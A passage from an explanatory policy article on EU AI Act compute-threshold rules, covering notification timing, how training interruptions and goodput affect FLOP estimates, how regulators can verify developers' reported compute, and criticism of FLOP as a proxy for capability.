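A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or within two weeks of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring actual and expected FLOP throughout training and after release.

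An overrun therefore has little effect on when the notice is due for a run planned to be above the threshold, because the developer files the notice before any chip fails. The overrun does delay the finished model and any test results that depend on it. A run planned for 90 uninterrupted days takes 117 at Beam's goodput, so the model and results would arrive almost four weeks later than an estimate that ignored stops would predict.

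Suppose a developer plans a run of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and then repeats a tenth of the steps. If repeated steps counted, the total would be about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could foresee crossing the threshold after a few weeks of failures, long before it happened, and the two-week notice period would start then. If repeated steps don't count, as seems more likely, the run needs no notice.

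The developer might instead change the plan, cutting the run short because it has lost weeks or extending it because it expects more training to produce a better model. Extending the run could take the compute for the kept steps over 10²⁵. The duty to notify would then begin when the developer decided to extend, even if further stops delayed the crossing. If a developer that has already notified cuts its run short, its model could end up below the threshold. The Commission's instructions on notification don't cover that case.

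Erben and colleagues recommend that developers include the uncertainty in the notice by reporting their expected hardware failure rates, a minimum and a maximum duration, and a timetable with milestones. They suggest one notice after the developer has committed its chips and shortly before training starts, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. The minimum and maximum durations would let the AI Office plan its own tests without assuming that the run would finish on time.

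SB 53 does not require a comparable notice of a run in progress. Its main disclosures about a particular model are due by the time the developer releases it, so an overrun that delays the release also delays the disclosures.

### Checking a developer's figure

Regulators need to check whether a reported figure is right and whether a developer has failed to report a run at all. Erben and colleagues surveyed ways to do both, and found none that gives complete assurance with existing technology and law.

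The simplest check on a reported figure is to compare estimates from different sources. Honest estimates from the chips and from the model can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. For Beam, an inspector who assumed 50% utilisation would get 3.9 times the model-based figure, and one who assumed peak speed would get 7.8 times. Both differences fall between these limits, so they would need an explanation but would not suggest a false report. Reflection's utilisation and goodput figures provide that explanation.

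Electricity use gives a partly independent estimate of compute, and the Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. Idle chips draw less power, so an energy record would show when a run had stopped. But it wouldn't distinguish repeated steps from kept ones, since both involve the same arithmetic.

Cloud companies could supply another check, since they know which machines a customer rented, for how long, and often how much data moved between them. But Erben and colleagues note that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a run. A record of Beam's rented racks would include the 768 chips that the main job didn't use, every restart, and the days the cluster spent on other work.

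An observer outside the company sees chips, hours and power but can't see which steps ended up in the model, so interruptions make a run look larger than it was. The effect is modest compared with the uncertainty about utilisation. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual utilisation range for language models, a factor of three, while goodput in the best-documented runs ranged from 52% to 97%, a factor of less than two. If goodput on much larger clusters fell to the 44% that Meta projected, the time a cluster was busy would become a noticeably worse guide to the size of the run.

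Developers already keep records of most of these facts. A log of completed steps and tokens, with the checkpoint from which each restart resumed, is enough to separate kept work from repeated work. The K2-Horizon team published such logs, so anyone can check its totals. The AI Office can request documentation from other developers without making it public. Its inspectors would learn more from a few such logs than from logs for every chip. Erben and colleagues consider per-chip logs unwieldy at 100,000 GPUs and recommend that regulators accept averages.

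Unreported runs are harder to find. Regulators could keep a register of large clusters, or require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks have to. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 44,000 of Beam's chips. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments. Regulators would also be unable to tell from a register which of the companies able to train a large model had done so.

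A finished model also gives some evidence of the compute used to train it. Language models trained with more FLOP generally predict text better, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported training compute. Steps lost in a rollback don't affect the finished model's performance, so this method fits the EU's rule. But a better training recipe also improves performance, so an unusually strong result is a reason to ask questions, not proof of a false report.

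Employees may be the best source because they know which runs took place, and in a large run many of them share the same logbook. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations.

### Compute as a first filter

Critics of these thresholds mainly argue that FLOP is a poor measure of what a model can do, an objection that has little to do with restarts. Erben and colleagues respond to the researcher Sara Hooker, who wrote in 2024 that the relationship between FLOP and capability is becoming less predictable, that the chosen numbers have no clear scientific basis, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date.

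Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount two years ago. Post-training can also change a model a great deal with very little computation. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AI2, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about one 80,000th of the computation in its original training, yet raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Letting a model work longer on each answer also improves the results, and it uses no training FLOP.

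Instead of compute, a regulator could base the threshold on test scores or training cost. A developer can estimate FLOP before training starts. Scores on standard tests measure capability more directly, but they are available only after training, and they change with the wording of the questions and the effort put into getting good answers. Training cost is also known in advance, and Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million. But chips get cheaper every year, and it is unclear whether the total should include salaries and failed experiments.

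The EU Act uses its compute threshold to identify the developers that have to come forward, but evidence about a model can change the outcome. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, although it bears the burden of proof and its obligations continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The US laws are less flexible, since SB 53 defines a frontier model by FLOP alone.

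This makes the threshold a reasonable first filter, but wrongly leaving a model out is harder to correct than wrongly including one. A developer whose model is wrongly included has a strong incentive to object, while the AI Office has to find capable models below the threshold itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

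The AI Office's limited capacity is another reason to raise the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues propose raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ ranged from 25 to about 2,000, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. With a higher threshold, the AI Office would have fewer models to examine but would rely more on its power to designate models below the threshold.

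Interrupted runs hardly affect this argument. Goodput of 77% changes an estimate by a factor of 1.3, while the EU and US thresholds differ by a factor of ten. If training methods improved threefold a year, about three months of progress would reduce the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 1.3. A special rule for restarts would do little to improve a regulator's figures. A standard way to count reinforcement learning, the least certain part of Beam's total, would help more, as would requiring developers to state the utilisation used in every estimate based on chips.
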